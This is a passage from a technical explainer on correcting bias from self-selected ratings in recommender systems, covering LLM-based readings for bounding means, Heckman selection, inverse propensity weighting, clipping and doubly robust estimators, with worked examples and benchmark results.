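subject to: Σ_y α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f) for every reading f

and: w(y) ≥ 0 for every rating y

The first line is the mean, because α(y) × (1 + w(y)) is the share of all customers, responding or silent, whose true rating is y. The second line requires the weights to reproduce the readings that the language model gave the silent customers. It relies on the independence assumption, which allows the same w(y) to apply to every reading. The new bounds are the smallest and largest means that satisfy the constraints, and they are sharp under the assumption.

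Without readings, the only constraint is that the customers who left no rating add up to the right total. The program can then assign all of them the lowest rating or all of them the highest, which gives Manski's bounds. Readings replace that constraint with one for each possible reading, so the interval can narrow but never widen.

If the shop has recorded traits that directly affect whether customers respond, such as customer type, it solves the program within each group of customers who share those traits and averages the results. The method also needs positivity, since α(y) is 0 for a rating that no respondent ever leaves.

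### The thousand customers again

Suppose the language model's reading is "satisfied" for 90% of customers who would give a 5 and 20% of those who would give a 1. The shop can see these rates among its respondents, where the reading is "satisfied" for 90 of the 100 who left a 5 and two of the ten who left a 1. The reading is also "satisfied" for 458 of the 890 silent customers, or about 51.5%.

Under the independence assumption, the rates of 90% and 20% also hold for silent customers. If s is the share of silent customers who would have given a 5, then

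0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.515

and s is about 0.45. So about 400 of the silent customers would have given a 5 and 490 a 1. Together with the respondents, there are 500 of each, and the mean is 3.

The linear program reaches the same answer. In numbers of customers, its constraints are

2 × w(1) + 90 × w(5) = 458

8 × w(1) + 10 × w(5) = 432

The only solution is w(1) = 49 and w(5) = 4, which corresponds to response probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, so the lower and upper bounds are equal.

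A more familiar way to use the readings gives a wrong estimate. The shop could find what share of respondents with each reading gave a 5, then apply those shares to the silent customers. Of the 92 respondents with the reading "satisfied", 90 gave a 5, and of the other 18, ten did. These shares predict about 688 ratings of 5 among the silent customers, and the estimated mean is 4.15. This calculation assumes that ratings are missing at random given the reading, meaning that respondents and silent customers with the same reading have the same distribution of ratings. Chen and colleagues instead assume that respondents and silent customers with the same rating have the same distribution of readings. If customers' ratings affect whether they respond, only Chen and colleagues' assumption can hold, unless the reading is perfect.

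With more than two possible ratings, a yes-or-no reading usually narrows the mean only to an interval, because there are two equations and more than two unknowns. In one of the paper's simulations, customers gave ratings from 1 to 6, and those with extreme opinions responded most. The interval ran from 3.893 to 4.132. The true mean was 3.900, so the midpoint was off by about 0.11. Nothing in the theory makes the midpoint more likely than any other value in the interval.

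In real samples, the estimated shares contain noise, so the constraints may contradict one another slightly. The researchers therefore allow small violations at a penalty and cap the weights. They compute confidence intervals by repeating the analysis on much smaller random subsets of the data. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the whole dataset, was unreliable. In the simulation, one of its confidence bounds held 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

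### The customer-service experiment

The researchers tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues from the retailer JD.com. Independent annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true mean. To decide which ratings to hide, they prompted a language model to simulate a customer with a randomly chosen personality and output the probability that this customer would leave a rating.

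Other language models supplied the readings. The researchers wrote twelve kinds of prompt, which varied in whose view the model should take (the particular customer's, a typical customer's or a service auditor's) and in what it should judge. With three models for the readings and three for the responses, these made 108 combinations, and the researchers drew the responses 100 times for each.

Adding readings cut the average width of the interval for the mean from 2.05 rating points to 0.23, a reduction of about 89%. The midpoint of the narrower interval missed the true mean by 0.06 on average, about 41% less than the classical methods did. The gain held for all nine pairings of models. Prompts with a yes-or-no answer gave the narrowest intervals, at 0.162 points, and auditor prompts did better than prompts that asked the model to imagine the particular customer.

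The narrower width is a more convincing result than the lower error. The error was 0.06, which is 41% lower than that of the classical methods. Their error was therefore about 0.10, so the readings reduced the error by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The estimate was easy for all the methods, because 69% of the dialogues were rated 4 and only two were rated 1.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes real ratings hard to predict. The annotators judged the same text that the language models read. A real customer might be angry about a late delivery that the transcript never mentions, and might be more or less likely to leave a rating because of it. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumption is roughly true, but it gives little evidence of how often the assumption holds in real shops.

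### Testing the assumption, and what happens if it fails

A shop cannot directly test whether readings are independent of responding given the true rating, because it does not know the silent customers' ratings. It can detect only extreme violations. In the two-value example, it would detect one if 95% of the silent customers had the reading "satisfied", because a mixture of 90% and 20% cannot exceed 90%.

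All the ratings were known in the experiment, so Chen and colleagues could check this assumption. They compared dialogues with the same rating and measured how much the simulated chance of responding differed between readings. The average gap was below 0.045 for every kind of prompt. They also ran a statistical test of independence, which rejected the assumption in about a quarter of the combinations, far more than the 5% expected by chance. The assumption was therefore often false, but only slightly, and the estimates remained good.

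Telling the language model about the customer's personality could make its reading a better guide to the rating, but personality also affects who responds. The researchers recommend impersonal, factual questions, such as whether the chat resolved the issue.

The two-value example shows how a failure would affect the estimate. Suppose that satisfied customers who stay silent tend to write curtly, so that the reading is "satisfied" for only 80% of them instead of 90%. The reading would then be "satisfied" for 47% of all silent customers. Still relying on the 90% it sees among respondents, the shop would conclude that 39% of the silent customers would have given a 5, and would estimate the mean at 2.77. The equations would still have an ordinary solution, so nothing would alert the shop to the error.

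For such cases, the paper offers a sensitivity analysis. Among customers with the same rating, the odds of staying silent may now differ between readings, but only by a factor that the analyst chooses. Suppose the shop allows the odds for each reading to be between half and twice the overall odds for that rating. In the example with curt customers, the possible means then run from 1.85 to 3.28. This interval includes the true mean of 3 and is still much narrower than the interval without readings, which runs from 1.4 to 4.96. But the shop cannot determine from the data whether a factor of two is large enough.

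### Other ways to get an answer, and their costs

The economist James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, replaces the missing information with a specific mathematical form. It has one equation for the outcome and another for responding:

Y = x·β + ε

R = 1 if z·γ + u > 0

Here x and z are lists of known traits, β and γ are lists of coefficients, and ε and u are errors that follow a joint normal distribution. If the errors are correlated, people with unexpectedly high outcomes are more or less likely to respond, and the mean among respondents is

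x·β + c × φ(z·γ) / Φ(z·γ)

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution, u has variance 1, and c is the covariance of the two errors. The analyst estimates γ from who responds, computes the fraction for each respondent, and includes it in the regression for the outcome. The correction is largest for people who were unlikely to respond.

To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume a normal distribution, including for outcomes that nobody saw. Ideally, z also includes a variable that affects responding but not the outcome, because otherwise the correction depends entirely on the curvature of that fraction. Chen and colleagues found that Heckman's model was less accurate than the midpoint of their interval, but they used the language model's reading as its explanatory variable. A good reading is related to the rating and affects responding only through the rating, which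 is nearly the opposite of what Heckman's model requires.

A variable that affects whether customers respond but not how they rate is called an instrument. The shop could create one by sending reminders to a random half of its customers. A reminder probably doesn't affect the rating, but a discount for leaving a review might make customers more generous. Suppose that 20% respond without a reminder, with a mean rating of 4.5, and 60% respond with one, with a mean of 3.8. The first group gives bounds of 1.7 and 4.9 on the true mean, and the second gives 2.68 and 4.28. Both sets of bounds apply because the groups are random halves of the same population, so the true mean lies between 2.68 and 4.28. Narrowing this range to a single number generally requires further assumptions about how the instrument, the rating and the decision to respond are related.

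The readings in Chen and colleagues' method are a weak form of what statisticians call a shadow variable. A full shadow variable satisfies the same independence assumption and also a completeness condition, under which the observed data determine the mean exactly. For ratings and readings with a few possible values, completeness means that the linear program's constraints have only one solution, as they did in the two-value example. A yes-or-no reading cannot satisfy this condition for ratings from 1 to 5, because two equations cannot determine five unknowns. Even a five-point reading fails if, for example, its answers have the same distribution for ratings of 3 as for ratings of 4. Dropping completeness lets Chen and colleagues use crude readings, but their method then gives an interval for the mean instead of a single value.

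Another recent approach obtains identification from the other variables in the same table. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, use neural networks to model the values and the mask, with hidden factors for each. They prove that the observed data determine the joint distribution of the values and the mask under two main conditions. First, whether an entry is missing may depend on the other entries in its row, even unobserved ones, and on hidden factors unrelated to the values, but given those, it may not depend on the entry's own value. Second, every row's probability of being completely observed must be at least some fixed positive number.

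The first condition is plausible in some medical data. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, doctors decide whether to do a lumbar puncture based on earlier examinations, since they cannot know what the puncture will reveal. But customers know their own opinions before deciding whether to share them, so for ratings the condition rules out the behavior that causes concern. The second condition is also demanding for a large catalog, since hardly anyone would rate all 1,000 songs.

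Xie and colleagues hid values in six standard datasets using rules that involved every variable, including the hidden one, so an entry's own value affected whether it was observed. Their model had the lowest error on all six. Correlations between variables probably helped, because the other entries in a row give some information about the missing one.

On Yahoo! R3, the model's advantage nearly disappeared. The paper accepts that people's opinions of a song probably affect whether they rate it, so the assumption used to prove identification probably does not hold for this dataset. Over 50 runs, the model's root-mean-square error on the random ratings averaged 1.1807, compared with 1.1818 for not-MIWAE and 1.1870 for GINA, two earlier neural-network models without the same identification guarantee. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between runs.

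## Weighting each rating by how likely it was to be seen

The shop in the last section could not work out from its own records how the chance of responding depends on the rating. If it learned those chances from another source, it could correct the average with one line of arithmetic. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought this correction to matrix completion from survey sampling and causal inference, where it was already standard. The title compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases the analyst learns the outcome only for the choices that somebody made.

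### A test that prefers the worse predictor

Their example is a small made-up table of film ratings. Half the viewers love horror and hate romance, so they would give every horror film a 5 and every romance a 1. The other half have the opposite tastes. Everyone would give every drama a 3. Viewers mostly rate what they love. *Building Recommenders and Search Engines by Re-using User Feedback*, Swaminathan's slides on the same work, gives the propensities as p for a film in the genre the viewer loves, p/2 for a drama and p/10 for a film in the genre the viewer hates.

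One predictor gives every horror film and romance a 5, regardless of the viewer's taste, but predicts the dramas correctly. Another predicts each viewer's horror and romance ratings correctly but gives every drama a 5. Each genre makes up a third of the table, so the first predictor is wrong by 4 points on a third of the cells, an average error of 1.33. The second is wrong by 2 points on a third of the cells, an average error of 0.67, so it is clearly better.

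The usual test gives the opposite answer. Suppose the table has 1,000 cells of each kind and p is 0.2. The analyst sees about 200 ratings from loved genres, 100 of dramas and 20 from hated genres. The predictor that ignores taste makes 20 errors of 4 points among these 320 ratings, an average error of 0.25 points. The predictor that knows taste makes 100 errors of 2 points, an average error of about 0.63 points.

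### The weighted estimate and its proof

Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed rating 1/propensity times. Let dᵢⱼ be the prediction error in a cell, Pᵢⱼ the cell's propensity and N the number of cells in the whole table. The weighted estimate of the average error is

(1/N) × Σ dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ, summed over the seen cells

In the film example, each rating from a hated genre counts 50 times and each drama rating counts 10 times. The estimates become 20 × 4 × 50 / 3,000 = 1.33 and 100 × 2 × 10 / 3,000 = 0.67, which equal the true errors.

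The proof that the estimate is unbiased is short. Let Rᵢⱼ be the cell's entry in the observation mask. The sum over seen cells is then the sum of Rᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ over all cells. Only the mask is random here, and the average value of Rᵢⱼ is Pᵢⱼ by definition, so

E[Rᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ] = Pᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ

Adding up the cells and dividing by N gives the true average error.

The proof requires positivity, meaning that every propensity is above zero, because the method divides by the propensities. It does not require the cells to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when one cell's appearance affects another's. The propensity can also depend on the rating itself, so the method can handle ratings that are missing not at random. However, the analyst has to know the propensities.

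For the thousand ratings from earlier, the propensities are 0.02 for a 1 and 0.20 for a 5, and the weighted mean is

(10 × 1/0.02 + 100 × 5/0.20) / 1,000 = (500 + 2,500) / 1,000 = 3

Weighting also corrects the test on held-out ratings. Weighting the 110 observed ratings gives root-mean-square errors of 2.58 for always predicting 4.64 and 2 for always predicting 3, the same errors as in the full table.

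The same formula can measure how good a set of recommendations is. The analyst replaces the prediction error with the rating a viewer would give a recommended film, and the result estimates how much viewers would have enjoyed the recommended films if they had watched them.

Reviewers for ICML, the conference that published the paper, disagreed about how much of this was new. One thought training with inverse propensity weights was already widely known, and that being the first to apply it to recommendation was a marginal contribution.

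### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weights of the seen cells add up to N on average, but not in every sample. Suppose twelve of the 1s are seen instead of ten. The weights then add up to 12 × 50 + 100 × 5 = 1,100, although the table has 1,000 cells. Always predicting 3 has a squared error of 4 in every cell, but the weighted estimate of its mean squared error is 4.4.

The self-normalized estimate fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

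Σ (dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ) / Σ (1 / Pᵢⱼ), with both sums over the seen cells

In the example, it gives 4,400 / 1,100 = 4, and it would give 4 for any sample. However, it introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

Self-normalizing does not always help. For the mean of the thousand ratings, the plain weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27 and the self-normalized one about 0.33. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports simulations in which self-normalizing reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and occasionally increased the error slightly.

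Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain why. They study estimates that subtract a constant β from every outcome before weighting and add it back afterwards:

β + (1/N) × Σ (xᵢⱼ − β) / Pᵢⱼ, summed over the seen cells

Here xᵢⱼ is the quantity the analyst wants to average. Plain weighting sets β to 0. In large samples, self-normalizing amounts to setting β to the true average, which is usually not the best choice. Jeunen and Gupta derive the β with the lowest variance and prove that, in large samples, it is at least as accurate as self-normalizing. For the thousand ratings, the best β is about 1.3, and it lowers the standard deviation to about 0.17. But finding that value requires data, and they regard self-normalizing as a convenient default for very small samples.

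### MovieLens with 5% of the table revealed

To test the estimates against known ratings, Schnabel and colleagues built a complete table from MovieLens 100K, a set of about 100,000 film ratings. They filled the gaps by matrix factorization, which gave almost every film an unrealistically high rating. They therefore kept the order of the values but reassigned the ratings to match the more realistic shares of 1s to 5s that Marlin and Zemel published.

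They then hid most of the ratings again. Ratings of 4 and 5 had the same propensity, which fell by a factor of four for each step below 4. This revealed 5% of the entries on average, with a mix of ratings close to that in the real data. The table below gives the mean absolute error of five artificial predictors, with estimates averaged over 50 random masks.

| Predictor | True error | Weighted estimate | Unweighted estimate |
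|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, except that some 1s become 5s | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Correct, except that some 4s become 5s | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.173 |
| One point too low, with 1s becoming 5s | 2.579 | 2.581 | 1.168 |
| True rating plus noise, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 1.304 | 0.912 |
| A 3 for ratings up to 3, otherwise a 4 | 1.320 | 1.314 | 0.387 |

The first two predictors make the same number of mistakes, but predicting a 5 for a hated film is a much worse mistake than overrating a 4. The unweighted estimates reverse the order of these two predictors because the mask hides nearly all the 1s. Random variation in the weighted estimates was small by comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.007 for the first predictor.

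The unweighted test was also inaccurate for recommendations. For the first predictor, the true value of a ranking score based on the top 50 films was 30.76. The weighted estimate was 30.64, and the unweighted estimate was 153.07.

The researchers chose the propensities in this test, so they knew them exactly. The test confirms the proof and shows that the random error is tolerable at this level of bias, but it does not show how well the weighting works when a service has to estimate its propensities.

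### Fitting the table with weights

An estimate of error can also guide the fitting itself. Schnabel and colleagues predict each rating as

Qᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ + c

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the lists of hidden traits from the low-rank model, aᵢ and bⱼ adjust for generous users and popular items, and c is an overall level. They choose these numbers to minimize

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Qᵢⱼ)² / Pᵢⱼ + λ × (Σ |uᵢ|² + Σ |vⱼ|²)

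where the first sum runs over the seen cells. The only difference from ordinary matrix factorization is the division by Pᵢⱼ. If all propensities are equal, the two methods are the same apart from a rescaling of λ. Existing software for large tables therefore needs little change.

Choosing λ and the rank also has to account for selection, because Marlin's results showed that the usual held-out test can pick the worst model. The researchers split the self-selected ratings at random into four parts, trained on three and computed the weighted error on the fourth. A rating has probability ¾ × Pᵢⱼ of being observed and used for training, and ¼ × Pᵢⱼ of being observed and used for testing, so they scaled the propensities by the same fractions.

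On the MovieLens table, weighted factorization consistently had a lower squared error than ordinary factorization as the strength of the selection varied. The comparison suits both methods unusually well, because the "true" table came from a matrix factorization.

Unlike the LaunchCast model, this approach estimates the mask and the ratings separately. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the ratings, and an error in the rating model cannot distort the propensities. One ICML reviewer considered this a strong practical advantage because almost any rating model can use the weights.

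### Two sources of propensities

Sometimes the analyst knows the propensities because the service controls what people see. An advertising system that picks ads at random, for example, only has to record the probability it used for each one. When users decide what to rate, the analyst must estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The first is called naive Bayes, and assumes that the propensity depends only on the rating's value. By Bayes' rule,

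P(seen | rating r) = P(r | seen) × P(seen) / P(r)

The self-selected ratings provide both factors in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all ratings in the table that equal r, and estimating it requires a small random sample of ratings. Of the thousand ratings, 110 (11%) are seen, and 10 of those are 1s. Half of the thousand are 1s, so the propensity of a 1 is (10/110) × 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.02.

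Marlin and colleagues estimated their five observation probabilities in the same way. An ICML reviewer called the need for random ratings a significant limitation, because well-known datasets such as Netflix and MovieLens have none.

Under naive Bayes, the total weight of the seen 1s equals N times the share of 1s in the random sample, however many there are. The same holds for every other rating, so the weighted mean of the self-selected ratings is exactly the mean of the random sample. The self-selected ratings add nothing to that mean, but they do add information about which users like which items.

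This also helps explain why estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate estimates than the true propensities in the MovieLens test. If twelve 1s are observed instead of ten, the estimated propensity rises from 0.02 to 0.024, and the 1s still count as 500 cells.

The second way is logistic regression, which needs no random ratings. It predicts whether each cell is seen from recorded features:

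Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · zᵢⱼ + βⱼ + γᵢ)))

Here zᵢⱼ lists what the service knows about the user and the item, w is a list of coefficients, and βⱼ and γᵢ allow for popular items and active users. The method assumes that ratings are missing at random, meaning that, given these features and adjustments, a rating has no further effect on whether the analyst sees it. *PUID* (2026) points out that if unrecorded traits affect both the rating and the mask, the estimated propensities differ from the true ones.

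In the example of the thousand ratings, if no recorded feature separates the people who would give a 1 from those who would give a 5, logistic regression assigns every cell a propensity of 0.11. The weights are then all equal, so the self-normalized mean stays at the unweighted value of 4.64.

### The bias from wrong propensities

Let P̂ᵢⱼ be the propensity that the analyst uses and Pᵢⱼ the true one. Repeating the proof with P̂ᵢⱼ in the denominator shows that the average estimate exceeds the true error by

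(1/N) × Σ dᵢⱼ × (Pᵢⱼ / P̂ᵢⱼ − 1), summed over all cells

Underestimating a propensity can distort the estimate far more than overestimating it, because an overestimate can at most remove a cell's contribution, while an underestimate can multiply it without limit. If the true propensity of a 1 is 0.02 and the analyst uses 0.04, the weighted mean of the thousand ratings drops from 3 to 2.75. If the analyst uses 0.002, the weighted mean rises to 7.5, on a scale that ends at 5. Self-normalizing keeps this second estimate on the scale, but gives 1.36, still far from the true mean of 3.

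Schnabel and colleagues stress that the propensities need not be perfect, only better than assuming they are all equal. They checked this on the MovieLens table by estimating the naive Bayes propensities from smaller and smaller random samples. Weighted factorization still beat ordinary factorization when the propensity estimates were severely degraded. An ICML reviewer asked whether this robustness might be specific to the one pattern of propensities they had simulated. The naive Bayes model also had exactly the right form for that test, because the mask depended only on the rating, so the only errors in the propensity estimates came from the small samples.

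### Small propensities and clipping

Even exact propensities cause trouble when some of them are small. If the cells appear independently, then with probability at least 1 − η the weighted estimate is within

(1/N) × √( ½ × log(2/η) × Σ (dᵢⱼ / Pᵢⱼ)² )

of the true error, where the sum covers every cell with a propensity below 1. Squaring 1/Pᵢⱼ lets the smallest propensities dominate. For always predicting 3 in the thousand ratings, the 95% bound is about 6.1. It would be about 1.6 if every cell had a propensity of 0.11, although the analyst would see about 110 ratings either way. The bound is very loose, but unequal propensities also raise the actual standard deviation, from 0.36 to 0.65.

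The problem is easier to see in a more extreme case. Suppose the propensity of a 1 is 0.002, so that on average only one of the 500 appears, and each 1 that appears counts 500 times. The analyst wants to estimate the squared error of always predicting 4.64, which is actually about 6.7. There is about a 37% chance that no 1 appears and the estimate is about 0.07, about the same chance that one appears and the estimate is right, and about an 18% chance that two appear and the estimate is 13.3. The estimates are correct on average, but they vary so much that a single one is of little use.

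Clipping replaces every propensity Pᵢⱼ below a floor M with M. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) proves, for clicks rather than ratings, that clipping never increases the variance but adds a bias from cells with propensities below M. A floor near 0 leaves the weighted estimate almost unchanged, and a floor of 1 removes the weighting. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) still describes clipping as widely used.

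In the extreme example, a floor of 0.01 makes each 1 count 100 times instead of 500. For always predicting 4.64, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 6.6 to 1.3, but its average also falls, from 6.7 to 1.4. The clipped estimate for always predicting 3 averages 2.4, although the true value is 4. So on average 4.64 again looks better than 3, the mistake that weighting was supposed to correct.

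*A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) measures the same trade-off between bias and variance in a simulated survey where the people least likely to respond had the largest outcomes. Raising the floor in two steps changed the bias of the weighted estimate from −0.168 to −0.190. For another estimator in the study, the bias grew from −0.005 to −0.010, but the standard deviation fell from 0.064 to 0.051, so the mean squared error fell.

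A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each seen rating. For the thousand ratings, it is 1,000² / 27,500, or about 36, so the 110 weighted ratings are equivalent to roughly 36 equally weighted ones. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if this number is below 1% of the actual sample. However, the check doesn't detect when a whole group of ratings is missing. If none of the 1s appears in the extreme example, the remaining 100 ratings all have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 100, which makes the estimate look reliable.

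### Yahoo! songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues tested weighted factorization on the LaunchCast data (Yahoo! R3) and on Coat, a dataset they collected themselves. Both include random test samples.

For Coat, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a simple web shop with filters and several pages of results. The researchers asked each worker to find the coat they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had explored, along with the 16 random ones. *CDR* (2023) reports 6,960 self-selected and 4,640 random ratings in total.

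Workers had already chosen to rate some of the coats they were randomly assigned. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026), which still uses the dataset, removed these from its test, leaving 2,960 of the 3,200 random ratings from 200 workers. The 240 removed are about as many as would overlap by chance.

For Yahoo!, the researchers estimated the propensities with naive Bayes, using 5% of the random ratings, and tested on the other 95%. For Coat, they used logistic regression on the worker's gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, and on the coat's type, color, intended gender and whether the shop promoted it. The table gives the mean squared errors on the random ratings.

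| Method | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Ordinary matrix factorization | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of ratings and mask | 2.175 | 1.214 |

The joint model is the 2014 model with separate factorizations for the ratings and the mask. Weighting cut the squared error of ordinary factorization by 48% on Yahoo! and 9% on Coat. On Yahoo! it also beat the best squared error then published, 1.115, from a model by Marlin and Zemel. That model had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.770 against 0.810 for weighting.

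The large gain on Yahoo! depended on the 2,700 random ratings, which ordinary factorization did not use. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* repeated the comparison with several kinds of propensity, and got these mean squared errors:

| Propensities based on | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 1.907 | 1.109 |
| How much each user rates | 1.712 | 1.109 |
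| How often people rate each item | 1.940 | 1.117 |
| Both of these | 1.979 | 1.117 |
| The rating, assuming 1s to 5s are equally common | 1.954 | 1.268 |
| The rating, with true shares from random ratings | 1.055 | 1.105 |

On Yahoo!, only the propensities that used random ratings came close to the published result, and three of the other four did worse than no weighting. On Coat, almost nothing made a difference, which the paper attributes to the smaller gap between self-selected and random ratings there. Ordinary factorization also scored 1.109 on Coat here, compared with 1.202 in the original paper, so most of the original gain could have come from how the researchers tuned the two methods.

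Later comparisons often exclude random ratings from training. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) does this to keep the comparison fair, and replaces naive Bayes with logistic regression in all the methods it tests. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting appropriate propensities as a major challenge.

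One proposed improvement is to calibrate the propensities, so that the analyst sees about 10% of the cells with an estimated propensity of 0.1, for example. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) found that weighting with uncalibrated propensities brought only marginal gains on Coat and Yahoo!, while calibrated ones brought significant gains. But calibration only checks the propensities against which cells were observed. In the thousand ratings, a propensity of 0.11 for every cell is perfectly calibrated and still leaves the mean at 4.64.

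Even with random ratings, weighting did not improve the order of the songs. In the comparison of propensities on Yahoo!, a score for each listener's top three songs was 0.351 both without weights and with the best propensities. This fits how naive Bayes weights work, since they depend only on the rating's value and lower the predictions overall, toward the level of the random sample. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would also reduce the squared error, without changing any listener's ranking. Schnabel and colleagues did not include this adjustment in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain on Yahoo! required weighting.

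## Adding a model of the missing ratings: doubly robust recommenders

Inverse propensity weighting uses only the cells that have ratings, so a single rare rating with a weight of 500 can dominate the estimate. Another approach is to predict the error in each empty cell and average these with the known errors. This avoids large weights, but predicting the errors is almost as hard as predicting the missing ratings. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) combines the two approaches by predicting an error for every cell, then using weighted errors from the observed cells to correct the predictions.

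### The estimate and its bias

Let dᵢⱼ be the true error in a cell, d̂ᵢⱼ the error that an imputation model predicts, P̂ᵢⱼ the estimated propensity and Rᵢⱼ the cell's entry in the observation mask. The doubly robust estimate of the average error is

(1/N) × Σ [ d̂ᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼ × (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ) / P̂ᵢⱼ ], summed over all cells

An empty cell contributes only its predicted error. An observed cell also contributes the difference between its actual and predicted errors, multiplied by 1/P̂ᵢⱼ to make up for similar cells that are empty.

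Averaged over all possible masks, Rᵢⱼ equals the true propensity Pᵢⱼ. One cell therefore contributes d̂ᵢⱼ + (Pᵢⱼ / P̂ᵢⱼ) × (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ) on average, and subtracting the true error leaves a bias of

(d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ) × (1 − Pᵢⱼ / P̂ᵢⱼ)

The bias is zero if either the predicted error or the estimated propensity is correct, so statisticians call the estimate doubly robust. If both are wrong, the two mistakes multiply. The table shows the bias for a cell with a true error of 4 and a true propensity of 0.02.

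| Predicted error | Estimated propensity | Imputation alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −1 | +16 | +4 |
| 9 | 0.04 | +5 | −2 | +2.5 |

In the first row, both models are moderately wrong and the doubly robust estimate has the smallest bias. (The bias of imputation alone would be −0.98 if the analyst used the true error whenever the cell was observed.) The last two rows show that combining the models can also increase bias. The doubly robust estimate is more biased than imputation alone if the estimated propensity is less than half the true one, and more biased than weighting alone if the predicted error is more than twice the true one.

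Even with exact propensities, a good imputation model makes the estimate more stable, because the large weights multiply only the difference between the true and predicted errors. If a cell has a true error of 4 and a propensity of 0.02, its contribution has a standard deviation of 28 under weighting alone. If the predicted error is 3, the doubly robust version reduces this to 7.

### Training the models together

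The errors change whenever the rating model changes, so a fixed imputation model would soon be out of date. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, their slides on the 2019 paper, describe how they train the two models together. The rating model minimizes the doubly robust estimate of its own error. The imputation model minimizes

Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / P̂ᵢⱼ, summed over the observed cells

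They tested the method on the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 and Coat, with these mean squared errors:

| Method | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorization | 1.891 | 1.257 |
| Factorization with imputed errors | 1.256 | 1.136 |
| Weighted factorization | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Doubly robust factorization | 0.966 | 0.990 |

Compared with weighting, the doubly robust method reduced the squared error by about 2% on Yahoo! and 9% on Coat. On two datasets without ratings of randomly chosen items, one from Amazon and one of films, imputation alone did slightly better on the usual test on self-selected ratings (0.868 against 0.871, and 0.767 against 0.782).

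### When both models are wrong together

A doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either its model of the missing ratings or its model of which entries are observed is correct. But when the ratings affect which entries are observed, both models usually fail for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues define the propensity as the probability of observing a cell given its features and its rating. An analyst cannot estimate that probability directly, because the rating is missing from every empty cell. A common solution is to fit a classifier that uses only the recorded features, such as the logistic regression in the previous section. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation*, leave the rating out of the definition. The imputation model also learns only from observed cells. Its training weights would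 correct for the selection if the propensities were right, so errors in the propensities also affect the imputation.

The consequence is easy to calculate for a group of n cells with the same features, of which the analyst observes m. The imputation model predicts the same error d̂ for all of them, and the classifier, if it fits well, gives each a propensity of m/n. The doubly robust total for the group is then

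n × d̂ + (n/m) × (sum of observed errors − m × d̂) = (n/m) × (sum of observed errors)

The imputation model's predicted error cancels out, so the estimate for the group is the average error of its observed cells.

In the earlier example of a thousand ratings, no feature separates the 1s from the 5s. Always predicting 4.64 gives an average squared error of about 6.7 over all the ratings, but about 1.3 over the 110 observed ones. An imputation model trained on the observed ratings predicts an error of 1.3 for every cell, and every cell has an estimated propensity of 0.11. Imputation, weighting and the doubly robust method all give 1.3, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Even if the imputation model used the true average of 6.7, the doubly robust correction would bring the estimate back down to 1.3.

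Propensities based on features therefore remove the bias only if the observed cells in each group are representative of that group. The cells are representative if the mask depends only on recorded features, or if it also depends on a hidden trait that affects how much people rate but not what they think of the items, as free time might. They generally aren't if the rating itself affects the mask, or if a hidden trait affects both the rating and the mask. Naive Bayes propensities can still remove the bias if the mask depends only on the rating's value.

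Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded trait affects both a rating and whether it is observed. *PUID* gives a user's salary as an example. The paper restates an earlier theorem that weighting and doubly robust estimates are both biased in this case, even if the models accurately estimate everything the recorded features imply. Including the hidden trait in the propensity would remove the bias, but the analyst has no record of the trait.

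### Reducing variance and calibrating the models

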